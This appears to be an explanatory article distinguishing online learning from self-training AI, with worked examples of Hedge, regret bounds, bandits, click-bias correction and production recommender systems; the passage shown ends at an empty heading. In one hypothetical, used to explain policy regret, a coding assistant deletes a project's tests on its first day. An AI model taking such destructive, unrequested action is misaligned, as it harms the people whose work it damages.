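# Where online learning ends and self-training AI begins

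## The question and the five parts of a learning loop

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by adjusting it to examples and feedback, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. The central part of a machine learning system is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input (an email, a search query, a chess position) and returns an output (a verdict, a ranking, a move). The output depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, people usually call these numbers weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

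In batch learning, engineers collect a dataset beforehand, fit the model to it and stop. In online learning, the data arrive one item or a few at a time, the model updates after each arrival, and engineers judge it by the running total of its losses. A program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, gets the meter reading a day later and corrects itself is learning online. "Online" refers to the timing of the updates and doesn't require an internet connection.

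Self-training has an older, narrow meaning and a newer, wider one. In the narrow sense, a model learns from examples that people have labelled, predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and then trains on its own predictions as though they were human labels. *Automated Labeling*, a post on a blog about machine-learning theory, explains that this is appealing because it turns a problem without given answers into one with given answers, which researchers understand much better. One of the post's examples is co-training, in which predictors look at different sources of data and, when they agree about an unlabelled item, their shared prediction becomes its label. In the wider sense, self-training is any process in which a system trains on its own outputs, such as proofs, computer programs or whole conversations, after something has scored or filtered them.

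Online learners and self-training systems both change in response to feedback, and they can look alike. What separates them? And if people control the data, the scoring or the release, how much do they also control what the system can learn?

### A dispute about Google

Readers of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, argued about this in 2013. On 24 September, Stuart Armstrong, who writes on the risks of AI, posted *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* there. He asked whether a general intelligence that was very good in one field would pick up skills in unrelated ones, and whether narrow AIs (programs for a single task) would help by giving it something to copy. His example of a narrow AI was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without being generally intelligent.

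One commenter doubted that any narrow AI trained itself yet. Watson could add to its store of knowledge, but only when told to, and people still did much of the work of deciding what belonged there. The commenter imagined an automatic loop that would add a piece of information, rerun Watson on a fixed set of questions with known answers, and keep the information if the results justified it. Such a system would have no basis for keeping information that didn't help with those questions.

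Another reader asked whether Google's search engine counts as self-training, since it reorders results according to what each user has clicked on. Two people who type the same query may therefore see different pages.

The commenter thought not, because the user supplies every data point. The engine adjusts the ranking after each click, but it can't measure whether the new ranking is closer to what the user wants until the user clicks again. On this view, Google was running the same online algorithm as always, with a separate set of clicks for each of its billions of users. The engine could perhaps check itself by rebuilding the ranking without some of the clicks and comparing the two versions, but it would need a rule for choosing which clicks to leave out.

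The commenter then arrived at a much more demanding definition. A self-training AI would need a rule for judging its own knowledge, and it would also have to judge whether proposed new rules for doing so were any good. The commenter left open whether it must also invent those rules. Even a system that could do all this would still have a gatekeeper as long as the user decided which data it could consider.

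The commenter had first ruled Google out because of who controls its inputs, but had ended with a definition based on how a system assesses itself. The commenter then issued a retraction, acknowledging that these are independent matters. Google's ranking did not assess itself in the required way, and it also worked from a very restricted set of inputs, but neither fact followed from the other.

The retraction holds up. A model can have very narrow inputs and still evaluate itself, as when it grades its own answers to a fixed list of a hundred algebra problems. A language model that goes through much of the public web in a single training run has very broad inputs but does no evaluating. Anyone who asks only whether a system "controls its own learning" will confuse the breadth of its inputs with whether it evaluates itself. The verdict on Google is less reliable, because Google keeps the details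 of its ranking private and the commenter was describing it from outside.

### Taking the loop apart

The user in the Google example gives the search engine a task by typing a query, and gives it feedback on the results by clicking on one. Naming these two roles separately clears up much of the confusion, and five names are enough to describe most learning systems.

Inputs are what the system works on. Candidates are the outputs it might give or learn from, such as answers, rankings, moves or practice tasks. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate. It may be a person, a click, a set of software tests or another model. The update changes the model based on the score. A gate is any point where someone or something can reject data, scores or an updated model.

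In a spam filter, for example, the inputs are the messages that arrive. Suppose the filter keeps a number for each word, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is above 5. A message containing "invoice", which has a 2, and "urgent", which has a 4, totals 6, so the filter chooses junk from its two candidates, inbox and junk. The user, who is the evaluator, finds the message there and presses "not spam". The update lowers each of the two numbers by 1, so the next message with the same two words scores 4 and reaches the inbox. (Other online learners keep a weight for each of several advisers and reduce the weight of those that are wrong.) For gates, the email provider may discard a burst of "not spam" reports that seems to come from a spammer's own accounts, or test the revised filter on old mail before using it on new mail.

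Suppose the provider wants the filter to learn without waiting for clicks. It could train the filter on the filter's own confident classifications, which is self-training in the older sense. Or it could use self-training in the wider sense, by adding a text generator that writes disguised versions of known scams and training the filter on the ones it misses.

| Part | Learns from clicks | Learns from its own labels | Writes its own practice spam |
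|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Incoming mail | Incoming mail that nobody has marked | A stock of known scams |
| Candidates | Inbox or junk | The filter's verdicts on that mail | Disguised rewrites of the scams |
| Evaluator | The user | The filter's own confidence | A script that checks whether the scam link survived the rewriting |
| Update | A small correction after each click | Nightly retraining on confident verdicts | Nightly retraining on rewrites that got through |
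| Gate | The provider's checks before release | The same checks | The same checks |

All three filters could use the same arithmetic for their updates, so an engineer couldn't tell them apart from the updates alone. They differ in where the training material comes from and what scores it. These differences matter in practice because when the filter in the middle column is confident but wrong, it trains on its own mistake.

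The click-driven filter learns from the user's label, not from its own outputs, even when the user is correcting its verdict. If the filter had given no verdict and the user had simply marked the message as wanted, it would have had the same label to learn from. Search rankings are harder to classify, because users can click only on results that the engine shows them.

### "It keeps updating after release"

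You can't identify a self-training system by whether it keeps changing once people are using it. The spam filter that learns from clicks changes every day, but it is a plain online learner. Many systems that do train on their own outputs no longer change by the time people use them.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies 340 of them as training-time self-iteration. In this category, a model generates data, rewards or teaching signals that change its own weights during a separate training phase. The definition doesn't require the weights to change again after that phase. A model could write a million practice solutions, learn from them, and then be released to users with fixed weights.

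A larger group of 393 papers deals with improvement during use, and Chen and colleagues sort these methods by how long the improvement lasts. A model can draft an answer, criticise it and revise it with its weights fixed, but the benefit disappears when the episode ends. Test-time training does change the weights in response to the current query or session, but the change lasts only for the session. The instructions, stored memories, tools and connecting code around the model can build up indefinitely. Chen and colleagues call this material the harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the scaffold, and describes changes to it as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which consolidate more slowly but are more stable.

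An assistant that recalls next month that a user is allergic to nuts need not have changed its parameters. It may have saved a note and put it back in front of the same model. These mid-2026 surveys do not describe language models as normally learning continually in the strong sense, in which the weights keep absorbing lasting lessons while people use the model. According to Chen and colleagues, improvement in use either is lost when the episode or session ends or accumulates outside the base weights. A company can train on records of use, but if it does this in a separate round and then ships the result, the lasting change still comes from a training phase. The survey may miss exceptions because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders know only what the leading laboratories publish about their work.

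The word "online" is used in more than one sense, which makes the question harder. In "online reinforcement learning" (reinforcement learning is training by reward), it often means what researchers otherwise call on-policy, which is that the training data come from the current version of the model being trained rather than from a fixed record of old behaviour. A language model can go through online reinforcement learning months before it has any users, by answering practice problems and learning from the scores. That is self-training, and it need not involve any stream of data from the outside world. An engineer who reports that a model "learns online" may therefore or may not mean that it adapts to its users.

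### "No human is involved"

Human involvement also doesn't distinguish the two, because an online learner can run without people and a self-training system can involve them. The program that forecasts electricity demand can run for years without human intervention, but it is still an online learner because all its feedback comes from an outside source, the meter.

People also play a part in systems that look highly autonomous. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving strategies as code so that it could generate, alter and test new ones. In their survey, Ren and colleagues report that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive strategies by hand. They follow a criticism made in 1987 by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is also a co-author of the survey. In terms of the five parts, EURISKO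 produced its own candidates, but a person did much of the evaluating.

Asking where people are involved in a learning loop is more useful than asking whether they are involved at all. Chen and colleagues take this approach in their survey, which places each system on two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, its policy (how it chooses outputs) through training, its evaluator, or the process of AI research. The second is who validates the improvement, and it has three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal comes automatically from a source such as a proof checker or reward model, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review.

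Chen and colleagues place nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the middle degree. This finding covers only published research, and it is rough, because the sample leans towards recent work (74 per cent is from 2026) and a single annotator classified the papers with the help of keyword rules. Still, if the pattern is even approximately right, a test that required people to be absent would exclude most of what researchers now call self-improvement.

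The commenter's 2013 definition would also exclude most of it. On the survey's grid, a system that judges new ways of judging itself belongs where the evaluator is being improved and the loop is closed. Chen and colleagues find the closed-loop row sparse throughout. In their account, bounded self-refinement uses a fixed outside evaluator, and it starts to become open-ended self-improvement when the system rewrites its own standard of "better".

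Ren and colleagues are less consistent about what counts as self-improvement. Their formal definition broadly includes any update that the system itself brings about by obtaining a change to its parameters or scaffold and committing it. But in their history of the field, they say that two early learning programs, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers player, were not fully self-improving because their learning algorithms stayed fixed. A language model that trains on its own filtered answers usually has a fixed learning algorithm too, so the same standard would exclude much of the modern work that the definition includes.

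The spam filter that learns from clicks also doesn't fit neatly into any of Chen and colleagues' three degrees, because a person supplies every score but nobody reviews the resulting changes. They had other systems in mind, and their second axis combines scoring the candidates with deciding which ones pass the gate, which the filter keeps separate. Neither axis covers who chose the inputs, which was the commenter's original complaint about Google.

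## How an online learner updates on outside feedback

A spam filter that learns from clicks must classify each message before the user indicates whether it was right. All online learning follows that order. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out that online learning interleaves testing and training, since each item first tests the model and then trains it.

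Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, sets this out as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a choice. Then the losses become known, one number for every option, giving how badly that option would have done in this round. The learner takes the loss of its own choice and updates before the next round begins. (Search engines and many other systems get feedback only on what they showed, which makes the problem harder.)

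Hazan makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so an opponent who wants the learner to fail may pick them. But he needs the losses to stay within a fixed range, because otherwise the first loss could be too large for the learner ever to make up. The set of options also needs some limit or structure. With endless unrelated options, the opponent could give a high loss to whatever the learner picked and zero loss to untried ones.

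### Regret

No learner can promise to make few mistakes against an opponent like that. If a coin toss decides the right answer to every yes-or-no question, every method is wrong half the time on average. Researchers therefore compare the learner with a set of advisers, which they call experts. An expert may be a person, but it is more often a formula, a fixed rule or another program. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of whichever expert turned out best:

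regret after T rounds = Σₜ (pₜ · ℓₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜᵢ

Here ℓₜᵢ is the loss of expert i in round t, ℓₜ is the row of all experts' losses in that round, and pₜ is the row of shares the learner assigns to the experts, which add up to 1. The product pₜ · ℓₜ is the average of the experts' losses, weighted by those shares. It is also the learner's expected loss if it follows one expert chosen at random, with the shares as probabilities.

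If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learner does about as well as the best expert. Regret can be measured for any learner, whatever its internals. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) measures it for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, on sequences of 100 rounds with four experts.

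### From crossing experts out to reducing their weights

Suppose one of 1,024 rules is always right but the learner doesn't know which. The Halving Algorithm, which dates from the 1970s, crosses out every rule that has made a mistake and predicts what the majority of the rest predict. Whenever the majority is wrong, it crosses out at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. But a single false label, such as a careless click, makes the learner cross out the correct rule.

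In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) reduced the weight of members that were wrong instead of crossing them out. Each member of the pool starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses the answer with more total weight. When the learner makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of every member that was wrong by a fixed number below 1, such as one half. If the best member makes m mistakes, the learner makes at most a constant times the sum of m and the log of the pool's size.

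But a learner that always follows the heavier side is predictable. Hazan gives an example with two experts, one who always answers A and one who always answers B. An opponent who can predict the learner's next answer makes the other answer correct every time. The learner is then wrong in all T rounds, while one of the experts is wrong in at most half of them. Picking an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, removes this factor of two. Littlestone and Warmuth analysed a version that does this.

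Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method from plain mistakes to any loss between 0 and 1. They describe a gambler who is tired of losing at the races, lets his friends bet for him, and divides each stake among them according to how well they have been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, updates every expert after every round:

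new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The learning rate η (eta) sets how strongly one round changes the weights. The learner divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get the shares for the next round.

For example, if there are three experts, A, B and C, and η is ln 2 (about 0.69), an expert with a loss of 1 has its weight halved, and one with a loss of 0 keeps its weight.

| Round | Shares of A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Learner's expected loss | Weights afterwards |
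|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 |

The learner's expected loss is about 2.02. The best expert, A, had a loss of 1, so the regret is about 1.02. The learner did worst in round 2, because it had just raised A's share of the weight to half and A was wrong. The final weights depend only on each expert's total loss (1, 2 and 3), not on the order of the rounds.

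### The bound and why it holds

In the example, the total weight falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.25 and 0.875. It drops by a third in the first round, when the learner's expected loss is two-thirds, by 37.5 per cent in the second, when the loss is 0.75, and by 30 per cent in the third, when the loss is 0.60. The proportional drop is always half the expected loss, so the total weight shrinks fast if the learner keeps losing. But the total can never be smaller than the best expert's weight, which shrinks only when that expert loses. The learner's losses therefore can't be much larger than the best expert's.

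In general, the argument gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8 for N experts, T rounds and a learning rate of η. The first term comes from not knowing at the start which experts are good, and it shrinks as the learning rate rises. The second comes from overreacting to single rounds, and it grows with the learning rate. In the example, the bound is about 1.84, while the actual regret is 1.02.

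The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

for losses between 0 and 1, as *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states in an equivalent form for rewards. With 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, this is about 107, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred rounds. The learning rate is then about 0.043, so a wrong expert loses about 4 per cent of its weight instead of half. Freund and Schapire's original formula allows about 217 for the same case. Later analysis halved the main term, but they had already pointed out that nobody could improve it by more than a constant factor in general.

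Adding experts raises the bound on regret only slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 107 with 10 experts and 186 with 1,000. The number of rounds affects the total more, but the average per round falls. After a million rounds with 10 experts, the bound is 1,073, or about one extra mistake per thousand rounds. The bound is also lower if the learner knows beforehand that the best expert will do well. If the best of the ten will lose no more than 100 in 10,000 rounds, Freund and Schapire's formula gives a bound of about 24.

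Saving up feedback and updating in batches weakens an online learner's guarantee. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) replaces T in the term ηT/8 with the sum of the squared batch sizes. If the 10,000 rounds come in batches of 100, that sum is a million, and the best bound for 10 experts rises from 107 to 1,073. A company that updates its model once a night therefore has a much weaker guarantee than one that updates after every click, even if both use the same data.

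### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound holds for every possible sequence of losses, but it limits only the gap between the learner's loss and the best expert's, so the learner can still do badly if even the best expert performs poorly.

Freund and Schapire apply Hedge to rock, paper, scissors, counting a lost round as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a win as 0. If the experts are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", and the opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order, each expert wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third. After 10,000 rounds, the best expert and the learner each have a total loss of about 5,000. The learner's regret is therefore close to zero, although a player who noticed the cycle could win every round. A fourth expert that always plays the move that beats the next one in the cycle would have no loss. The regret bound for four experts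 is 83, so adding this expert cuts the learner's total loss from about 5,000 to at most 83. The algorithm is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from whoever thought of the fourth expert.

The benchmark is also a single expert for the entire sequence. If one forecaster of electricity demand is good in winter and another in summer, matching the better of the two over the whole year isn't much of an achievement. Littlestone and Warmuth addressed this by keeping each expert's weight above a floor, so that an expert could recover quickly after doing badly. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) describes the modern form, which compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that has at most m switches. The regret is then of the order of √(Tm log(KT)) for K experts, so allowing more switches weakens the guarantee.

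A more serious gap appears when the learner's choices change the situation it will face later. If a coding assistant deletes a project's tests on its first day, every option does equally badly from then on. Its regret stays low because ordinary regret compares the options only on the damaged project, not on the project with its tests intact. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, policy regret, which judges each alternative on the history it would have produced. The paper shows that if the effects of a choice can persist without limit, no learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Such guarantees become possible when each choice affects only a limited number of later rounds.

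### A continuous range of options

Hedge needs a list, but many learners choose from a continuous range, such as every possible setting of the numbers in a spam filter. The classic method for this is online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich published in 2003. After each round, it works out which small change to the parameters would have reduced the latest loss most steeply, and moves them a little in that direction. If this takes them outside the permitted range, it moves them back to the nearest permitted point:

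new x = the permitted point nearest to x − η × (slope of the latest loss at x)

Suppose the learner forecasts demand of 4 gigawatts and the meter then reads 7. If the loss is the squared error, its slope at 4 is 2 × (4 − 7) = −6. With η = 0.1, the next forecast is 4 + 0.6 = 4.6.

The standard guarantee requires convex losses, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never runs below the graph. A convex loss has no separate valleys where the learner could get stuck. If the range and the slopes are also bounded, the regret against the best fixed setting grows at most in proportion to √T, as it does for Hedge.

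Hazan treats spam filtering this way, using filters that keep a number for each word, with a limit on the overall size of the numbers. There are infinitely many such filters, but none takes word order into account, so each filter gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score. Gradient descent can't find a filter that tells them apart, however much feedback the user gives.

### Can an online learner only reweight what it was given?

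An online learner with a fixed list of experts can't use feedback to add a new one. An expert that isn't on the list has in effect a weight of zero, and each update multiplies the weights, so it stays at zero. For example, *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) uses exponential weights to choose among K steering policies, which adjust an AI coding agent's internal activity while it works. In the simplest version, the learner picks one policy for an entire task and updates its probabilities from the task's total reward. After any number of tasks, it still has probabilities for only the same K policies.

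A learner that only reweights its options can still do well when all of them do badly, because a mixture is sometimes better than everything in it. That can't happen in the plain experts setting, where a fixed mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses. But Hazan sets an exercise, which he credits to Claude Shannon, about two stocks that both lose money while an even split between them makes money. For example, if one stock triples on odd days and falls to a quarter of its price on even days, and the other does the reverse, £100 in either stock becomes about £24 after ten days. An investor who divides the £100 equally between them every morning multiplies it by 1.625 each day and ends with about £12,800.

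Voting can have a similar effect. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, combine the answers of several large language models and adjust each model's voting power according to how well it predicts. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a simple majority of them is right 78 per cent of the time. (Models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors, so the real gain is probably smaller.)

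Freund and Schapire took this further with boosting, a batch method they derived from the same kind of update. Boosting puts weights on the training examples, and in each round it calls an outside routine for a new rule of thumb that does slightly better than chance on the weighted examples. If every rule is right on 60 per cent of the weighted examples in its round, their formula gives a combined error on the training set below 0.3 per cent after 300 rounds. The finished predictor can be far more accurate than any single rule, but it still depends on the outside routine to supply every rule.

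Littlestone and Warmuth's list is a pool of algorithms, which may themselves learn. In one of their examples, they run several copies of a learning program with different settings and use the weights to identify which setting suits the data. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (2025) studies experts that improve whenever the system selects them for training. The master program in such a system only adjusts the weights, while the experts themselves get better.

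Littlestone and Warmuth even allow an infinite list of experts. Their learner then makes at most a constant times (log i + mᵢ) mistakes, where i is an expert's position on the list and mᵢ is the number of mistakes that expert makes. Moving an expert from first to millionth place therefore adds only a modest number of mistakes to the bound. In principle, the list could include a vast range of prediction programs and supply almost anything a learner might need. The obstacle is computing time, because the learner has to run the programs to score them. Littlestone and Warmuth warn that a pool small enough for a good mistake bound can still be much too large to be practical.

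### Large neural networks

A neural network avoids part of this obstacle. Its engineers choose an architecture, which determines every function the weights can produce. Training moves from one setting of the weights to the next without running all the others. Formally, training still selects a function from a class that people specified, so it is correct to say that the network "only reweights" its options. But that description is not very informative, because nobody has listed the functions in the class, and the trained network may compute one that no person had thought of.

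The mathematical guarantees are also much weaker for neural networks, since a network's loss is generally not a convex function of its weights. Researchers can prove restricted results for very wide networks. *Generalized Prediction Set with Bandit Feedback* (2026) compares its learner with the best network in a small ball around the starting weights, and the ball's radius shrinks as the network gets wider. We can infer little from this about a network whose weights have moved far from where they started.

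A rich class has a different limit. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes learning as selection from a set of prediction rules. A small set is likely to contain only weak rules. A large set is more likely to contain a strong rule, but also more likely to contain a poor one that looks good by luck. The textbook's extreme example is predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an odd or an even day. If there are 100 students and the set contains every possible assignment of odd and even to them, one of its rules must be perfect. After seeing 50 students, the learner can find a rule that fits all of them, but it can only guess for the other 50, so its expected error across all 100 is at least a quarter.

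Hedge does no better with this set of 2¹⁰⁰ rules. Over 100 rounds its regret bound is about 59, while tossing a coin would lead to a regret of about 50, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Real tasks, unlike birthdays, usually have patterns to find, which is why large networks can learn so much from limited data. Still, the example shows that when the class is very large, the learner can have the right answer among its options but lack enough outside feedback to pick it out.

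### Experts who arrive later

The claim also weakens if the list can grow. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers systems that pass some decisions to people or other programs, where annotators join and leave and automated parts break down. An older method uses specialist or "sleeping" experts, which give advice only on some items. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a version in which only the awake experts contribute to a prediction.

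These methods handle absences, but a new option with no history also needs a starting weight. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) addresses this in games where a program begins with a few strategies and adds others during play. It can give a new strategy the weight it would have had if present from the start, by calculating how it would have done against the opponent's earlier moves. In the paper's bound, each round before the last arrival may add up to 2 to the total regret, even if the program restarts with equal weights after that arrival. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing while strategies keep arriving. If the last strategy arrives after 1,000 rounds, those rounds can add 0.2 to the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds, but only 0.002 after a million.

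A learner with a growing list of experts can acquire abilities that nobody gave it at the start, and it matters a great deal who adds to the list. When engineers write each new expert, they control what the system can become, as they did with the fourth player of rock, paper, scissors. But a program can also build the experts. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) constructs them from the inputs of earlier rounds and points out that the usual guarantee still applies, because it doesn't require fixed experts. A system that kept writing new experts and retained those with low losses would be producing its own candidates, much like a model that trains on its own filtered outputs, even if every loss still came from outside.

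## Ranking systems that learn from their users

After each round, a learner that uses Hedge receives the result that every expert would have had. A news site gets much less feedback. If it puts a football story at the top of its front page, it can record whether the reader clicks on that story, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on one about the election. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about what the other machines would have paid.

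A learner with bandit feedback has to divide its choices between exploiting the options that have done best so far and exploring others to collect more data. If it always shows the story with the best record, a good story that gets no clicks from its first few readers may never appear again, but if it explores too much, it wastes readers' time on poor stories. A contextual bandit makes this trade-off separately for each reader, using numbers, called features, that describe the reader and the stories.

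### LinUCB

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed a contextual bandit called LinUCB and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page. It works like this:

1. A reader arrives, and the program looks up the reader's features.
2. For each article in the pool, the program estimates the probability of a click and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
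3. It shows the article with the highest total.
4. It records whether the reader clicks.
5. It updates the estimate and the bonus for that article.

The total for article a is

score = x · θₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

Here x is the list of features, and θₐ is a list of weights that the program fits to the clicks on article a. The matrix Aₐ records which kinds of reader have already seen the article, so the square root is large for unfamiliar kinds of reader and shrinks as data come in. The engineers choose the number α, which sets how much the program explores.

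The formula becomes simple arithmetic if the features only record which of two groups a reader belongs to, such as sports fans and everyone else. For a sports fan, the estimate is the article's clicks from sports fans divided by n, where n is one more than the number of times sports fans have seen it. The bonus is α divided by the square root of n. Suppose α is 0.5, sports fans have seen article A 99 times and clicked 10 times, and they have seen article B 24 times and clicked twice.

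| Article | Estimated click rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.5/10 = 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 2/25 = 0.08 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 | 0.18 |

LinUCB shows B to the next sports fan, even though A has the better record, because B's true click rate is more uncertain. If eight sports fans in a row ignore B, its score drops to just under 0.15 and the program goes back to showing A.

In this version, a click on one article doesn't change the estimates for the others. Li and colleagues also built a hybrid version in which all articles share some weights. If teenagers click on one story about music players, the hybrid can raise its estimate for a similar story that no teenager has seen.

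### The Yahoo test

The most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one story from a small pool that human editors refreshed every hour. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo picked the story from this pool at random and recorded whether the reader clicked. Li and colleagues used one day of these records to choose settings such as α. They then compared algorithms on records from a later week, which covered more than 33 million visits.

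Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying records of past visits, so it never chose a story for a live reader. For each visit, they checked which story the algorithm would have picked. If its pick matched the story that Yahoo had shown, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they skipped the visit, since nobody knows how that reader would have reacted to a different story. With 20 stories in the pool, the replay would use about one visit in 20. Yahoo had picked the stories at random, so the counted visits are a fair sample, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved live, assuming that visits are independent.

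The baseline was an algorithm called ε-greedy, which explores by occasionally picking a story at random and otherwise picks the one with the best overall click rate. Its estimates earned 1.596 times as many clicks as random selection. LinUCB's earned 1.795 times as many, which is 12.5 per cent more than ε-greedy. (Both figures are for readers who get the story with the highest current estimate while the exploring happens on other visits.)

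Most of this gain came from using features. When Li and colleagues gave ε-greedy the same features as LinUCB, it beat the baseline by 10.8 per cent, so the uncertainty bonus added little. The bonus mattered more when data were scarce. With only 1 per cent of the data to learn from, the hybrid version of LinUCB beat the baseline by 20.1 per cent, while ε-greedy with the same features beat it by 8.8 per cent.

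The replay also can't show what would happen if LinUCB ran the front page for months. The readers in the records were shown stories picked at random, so their clicks are no evidence of how people would behave once a page had adapted to them.

### Correcting clicks for position

Showing random results makes a ranking worse during the experiment, so many companies prefer to learn from clicks on their ordinary rankings. These clicks are biased, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. One fix is to assume that a user who skips the first two results and clicks on the third prefers it to the first two. But this method can only find preferences that contradict the current order, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that algorithms trained this way tend to reverse the ranking.

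An alternative is inverse propensity scoring. In the basic model, a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance that they look, called the propensity, depends only on the result's position. Dividing each click by the propensity of its position gives more weight to clicks in positions where few people look.

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Of these, 40 per cent would find result A relevant and 60 per cent would find result B relevant. But A is in first place, where 90 per cent of them look, and B is in fifth place, where 30 per cent look.

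| Result | Clicks | Propensity | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in first place | 360 | 0.9 | 360/0.9 = 400 |
| B, in fifth place | 180 | 0.3 | 180/0.3 = 600 |

The raw clicks make A look twice as good as B, but the corrected counts give the true number of people who want each result.

To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues run a small experiment in which they randomly swap results from lower positions into first place. A result is just as relevant in either position, so the difference in clicks shows how much less attention the lower position gets.

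The correction fails for results that users had no chance of seeing, because these have no clicks to reweight. The proof that the method is unbiased therefore requires every relevant result to have a propensity above zero. Very small propensities also make the estimates unstable. If only 1 per cent of people looked as far as B, it would get about six clicks, each counting as 100, and one extra click would raise its estimate by about a sixth.

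### Three production systems

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that updates its model from users' reactions within minutes. ByteDance uses the system in a product called BytePlus Recommend.

Monolith logs the features behind each recommendation separately from what users do, such as clicking or liking. A program called the joiner pairs each action with the matching features to make a training example. A user may buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk. Users ignore most of what they see, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored items and adjusts its predictions to compensate.

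One copy of the model trains on these examples as they arrive, while another serves users. The models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. But most of that is tables with a row of numbers for each user or item, and only a small share of the rows change in a short period. Monolith therefore copies only the changed rows, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 changed rows would come to about 400 megabytes. All users share the same neural network, whose weights change much more slowly, so Monolith copies those once a day, when traffic is low. The serving copy can therefore combine a user's row from a minute ago with network weights from the day before.

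Liu and colleagues tested whether fast updates help by training a model on the first five days of a public seven-day log of advertising clicks, then simulating updates over the last two. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. It was about 79.4 per cent without updates, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours and 79.80 per cent with updates every half-hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. This gain is far bigger than in the simulation, but it is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues give neither the underlying values nor how often the comparison model retrained.

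Court documents now reveal some of what the LessWrong commenter had to guess about Google in 2013. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a ruling in the US case over Google's search business, which found that Google trains a system called Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from all users worldwide. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to receive as much data. In Navboost, one person's clicks can affect another person's results, whereas the commenter had pictured a separate set of clicks for each user. Training on a stored window of 13 months sounds closer to repeated batch learning than to an update after every click.

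The social network X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. According to the accompanying description, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) gives likes as an example of a reaction that raises the score and blocks as one that lowers it.

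Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −20 (these are not X's real weights). A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a block then scores 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. Users supply the reactions, but whoever sets the weights decides how many likes make up for one block. The network's input also includes the user's past reactions, so the feed can respond to a new like even if the network's own weights stay the same.

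### When the ranking changes the data

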